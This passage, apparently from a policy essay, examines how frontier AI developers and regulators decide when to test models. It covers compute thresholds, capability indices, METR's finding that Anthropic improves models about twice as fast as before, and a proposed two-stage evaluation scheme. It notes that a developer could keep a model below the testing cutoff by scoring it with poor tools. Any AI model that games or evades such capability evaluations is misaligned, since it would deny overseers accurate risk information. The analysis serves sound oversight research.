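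The proxy fails because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute required falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁵ about 15 months later, and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but the threshold would then cover more and more small developers, most of them far from the frontier.

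Outsiders also have trouble measuring compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, that Claude Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations to train. Kaplan says that public estimates have typically been too high. A regulator with access to the company's records can check such estimates, but the public can't. Still, a compute threshold works reasonably well for the easiest job, which is prompting a developer to notify someone before training starts. The Kaplan figure is a strong reason not to treat a model below the threshold as safe.

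### How companies combine general and specific measures

The companies' early frameworks tried to account for better methods by using *effective compute*, the compute that older methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. If better methods alone raised effective compute sixfold a year, models would reach these thresholds about every five, nine and twelve months, respectively. The differences reflect judgments about how much a model can change before its last test results stop being informative.

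In all three cases, the general measure only determined when to test. Biological and cyber thresholds have always depended on specific capabilities. Within each field, OpenAI's April 2025 framework first uses inexpensive automated tests to indicate whether a model may have crossed a threshold, then checks the result with closer investigations. Google DeepMind similarly uses early-warning tests with alert levels below its critical levels.

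General progress plays a larger part in the thresholds for automated AI research, where progress itself is the danger. OpenAI's highest threshold in the 2025 framework includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind refers to AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Anthropic's July 2026 policy is the most explicit. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, it has two conditions:

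1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more compute or other inputs.

A threshold on the rate avoids having to decide which index value is dangerous. It also stays meaningful if the scale's zero point or unit changes, though, as with the ECI, equal distances on the scale may not represent equal gains in ability. But applying this threshold requires an index precise enough to measure a change in slope, and some way to identify what caused it.

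### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic had reason to want a better measure than its staff's impressions. METR's review of the February 2026 risk report found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. A later survey had 130 responses, but even a perfect survey would not show how much overall progress had sped up. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought they would need to be about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on compute. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that a genuine fourfold speed-up in the work would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. An index avoids this dispute because it measures progress directly.

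Anthropic's version of the ECI (sometimes called the AECI) uses Epoch AI's method with different data. According to the reference pages *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* and *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a score of 160 on one index is not comparable with 160 on the other. Keeping benchmarks secret reduces the risk of contamination but prevents outsiders from recalculating the index. *Over eight months of progress in two* adds that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

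To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its best models' scores, much as Ho and colleagues did, but chooses the date of the break instead of estimating it from the data. When Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview in April 2026, the result depended heavily on where it put the break:

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
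| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second break came only two months before Mythos Preview, so the steeper line is based on very little data. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview was a single data point, which an unusual jump in training compute might explain.

Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and seemed to support that caution. A line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead, which is within the margin of error. Its score is weak evidence against acceleration, however, because Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller class of models than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had presumably finished much of the work on it before it could use Mythos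 Preview to help. The slope calculation also excluded Opus 4.7 because it scored lower than a model that Anthropic had already released to partners.

Whether a slope meets the "twice as fast" condition also depends on the baseline. A slope of 28.8 points a year would meet it with a baseline of 13.6, which doubles to 27.2, but not with a baseline of 15.5, which doubles to 31. Refits of the index may account for part of the difference between the baselines, but a rule with a numerical trigger has to specify which version of the index to use.

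### METR's assessment

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and it added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

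For a fuller assessment, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, hiring and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

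| METR's estimate | Pace relative to before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR combined the index with other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and progress on messier ones may be slower. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that growth on real research tasks between June and October was much slower than benchmark forecasts would suggest.

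The interval for the index includes 2, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has met the first condition in its policy. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the ratio exceeds 2. People who have looked at much the same evidence disagree. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, judges that it already has.

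The second condition is also open to interpretation. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. This satisfies a rule that requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the increase, but not one that requires AI alone to double the pace.

Readers can do little to check METR's guess because of Anthropic's redactions. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These protections are useful, since readers at least know that something is missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an independent reader with full access might disagree.

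### Two explanations of the trend break

nostalgebraist has proposed an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. As mentioned earlier, the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because of OpenAI's reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons that October. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024. They have one in late 2025, of about the same size, and it is visible in the public index too. nostalgebraist asks why one shouldn't conclude that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply reached Anthropic a year late. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

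This is a serious objection. If each company had a single doubling at a different time, the industry as a whole would not have sped up twice, which could be why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR suggests two other readings, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The two explanations of the break make different predictions:

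| Evidence | Reinforcement learning arrived late | AI is speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning | Rises sharply around the break | Need not change at the break |
| Pretraining loss | Trend stays about the same | Falls faster, if AI also helps with pretraining |
| OpenAI's scores | No second break | A second break once its agents are good enough |
| Anthropic's scores from now on | Rise steadily or slow down | Rise faster as the models improve |

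The evidence is mixed. Loss fell faster in 2026 at OpenAI and, less clearly, at Anthropic, and late reinforcement learning would not explain that. However, the public index did not accelerate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This counts against one version of nostalgebraist's account, but Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without changing the total. METR saw Anthropic's data on both stages, and publishing how compute was split between them in 2025 would do more to settle the dispute than another year of index scores.

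There may have been a jump as well as a change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in pace afterwards, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph with both a jump and a new slope, and found that a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well, or 1.69 times if the new line starts ten weeks after Mythos Preview. These are informal fits to a published graph, but they show that a reasonable choice of curve can move the result well below 2.

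dprkay lists other possible causes, including hiring, which two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned as a major factor. Another researcher at Anthropic favoured a non-AI explanation, and the redactions removed it. On balance, AI assistance seems likely to explain part of the acceleration, because several kinds of evidence point that way and METR had seen the redacted data. The 80% figure deserves much less confidence. A randomised trial that gave some research teams the newest model and others an older one could measure the effect of AI separately, though it would need to run for months and include the teams' access to compute.

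### A general score first, specific tests second

An index that can't settle whether progress has doubled could still help to select models for testing. A two-stage system might work like this:

1. Before training, the developer reports the planned compute, so that evaluators know what is coming.
2. After training, evaluators measure the model's general score with the best tools available. They repeat this after any substantial further training.
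3. If the score exceeds a low cutoff, the model goes on to biological, cyber and autonomy tests. Models trained on biological sequences or large amounts of security data go straight to those tests, whatever their general score.
4. Only the specific tests determine whether the model needs safeguards, restrictions or a halt.
5. Evaluators also run the specific tests on a random sample of the models below the cutoff.

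Among 1,000 imaginary models with the earlier normal curves and a correlation of 0.9, about 159 are dangerous. This example assumes that the specific tests catch 90% of the dangerous models they examine and wrongly stop 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Models given specific tests | Dangerous models released | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| General score alone, cutoff at 1 | 0 | 43 | 43 |
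| Specific tests for every model | 1,000 | 16 | 84 |
| General score above 0.5, then specific tests | 309 | 24 | 16 |

The two-stage rule needs fewer than a third as many specific tests as testing every model, and it stops far fewer harmless models, but it releases eight more of the dangerous ones. If that is too many, evaluators can lower the first cutoff to 0. The first stage would then miss fewer than 1% of dangerous models and send half of all models on to the specific tests. Testing every model may be practical when only a few companies release frontier models, and the first stage then adds little. It becomes more useful as the number of models, modified copies and updates grows.

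The random sample is a check on the 0.9, which is an assumption. In this example, nine of the 691 models below the cutoff are dangerous. Testing 50 of them at random would give a slightly less than 50% chance of finding at least one dangerous model, and testing 200 would give a chance above 90%. If evaluators found several in a sample of 50, they would know that the general score was missing more dangerous models than expected.

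Evaluators can also use the general score to decide when to retest. If they repeated the specific tests after every 3-point gain on Anthropic's index, they would retest about every 11 or 12 weeks at 13.6 points a year, and about every six weeks at 1.9 times that rate. On a fixed six-month schedule, the index would rise almost 13 points between tests at the faster rate, nearly as much as it rose in a full year at the earlier rate.

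The calculation assumes that companies measure general capability honestly. If a company tested its model with poor tools, the general score could fall below the cutoff, and the model would never be given the specific tests. The first stage of a two-stage system is therefore the more attractive one to manipulate. A two-stage system also doesn't help when models saturate the specific tests in the second stage. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releases partly by arguing that a model's risk is below some limit. When a model passes every specific test, those tests can no longer support that argument, and a general score can't replace them. The developer then has to treat the model as dangerous or pay for harder tests.

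### Who holds the tests and sets the cutoff

A company shouldn't choose its own cutoff, even if it is honest, because it pays for false alarms in lost sales and staff time, while the public bears most of the harm from a miss. In the earlier example, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right policy is to test any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the company would suffer only a tenth of the harm from a miss, it would calculate a cutoff of about 9% and leave about 5% of dangerous models untested instead of fewer than 1%.

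A public authority is better placed to weigh these consequences, and it should publish the cutoff before seeing the score. For a rule based on slopes, it would also have to set in advance the baseline period, the benchmarks and the method of choosing the break. Otherwise a company near the cutoff could choose among defensible analyses, and METR's range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much freedom it would have.

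The tests need to stay secret from developers, so the authority would have to hold them or entrust them to an independent evaluator. The evaluator needs the finished model, a version of it without safeguards, and enough computing time to bring out its abilities. Developers know their models best and can help with the tools, but the evaluator should run the tests. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

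Anthropic has promised part of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They would monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. The compute data could help to distinguish between nostalgebraist's explanation and METR's. But the company can withdraw voluntary access, so a regulator that wanted to act on the results would need a legal right to the evidence, including the parts that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers.
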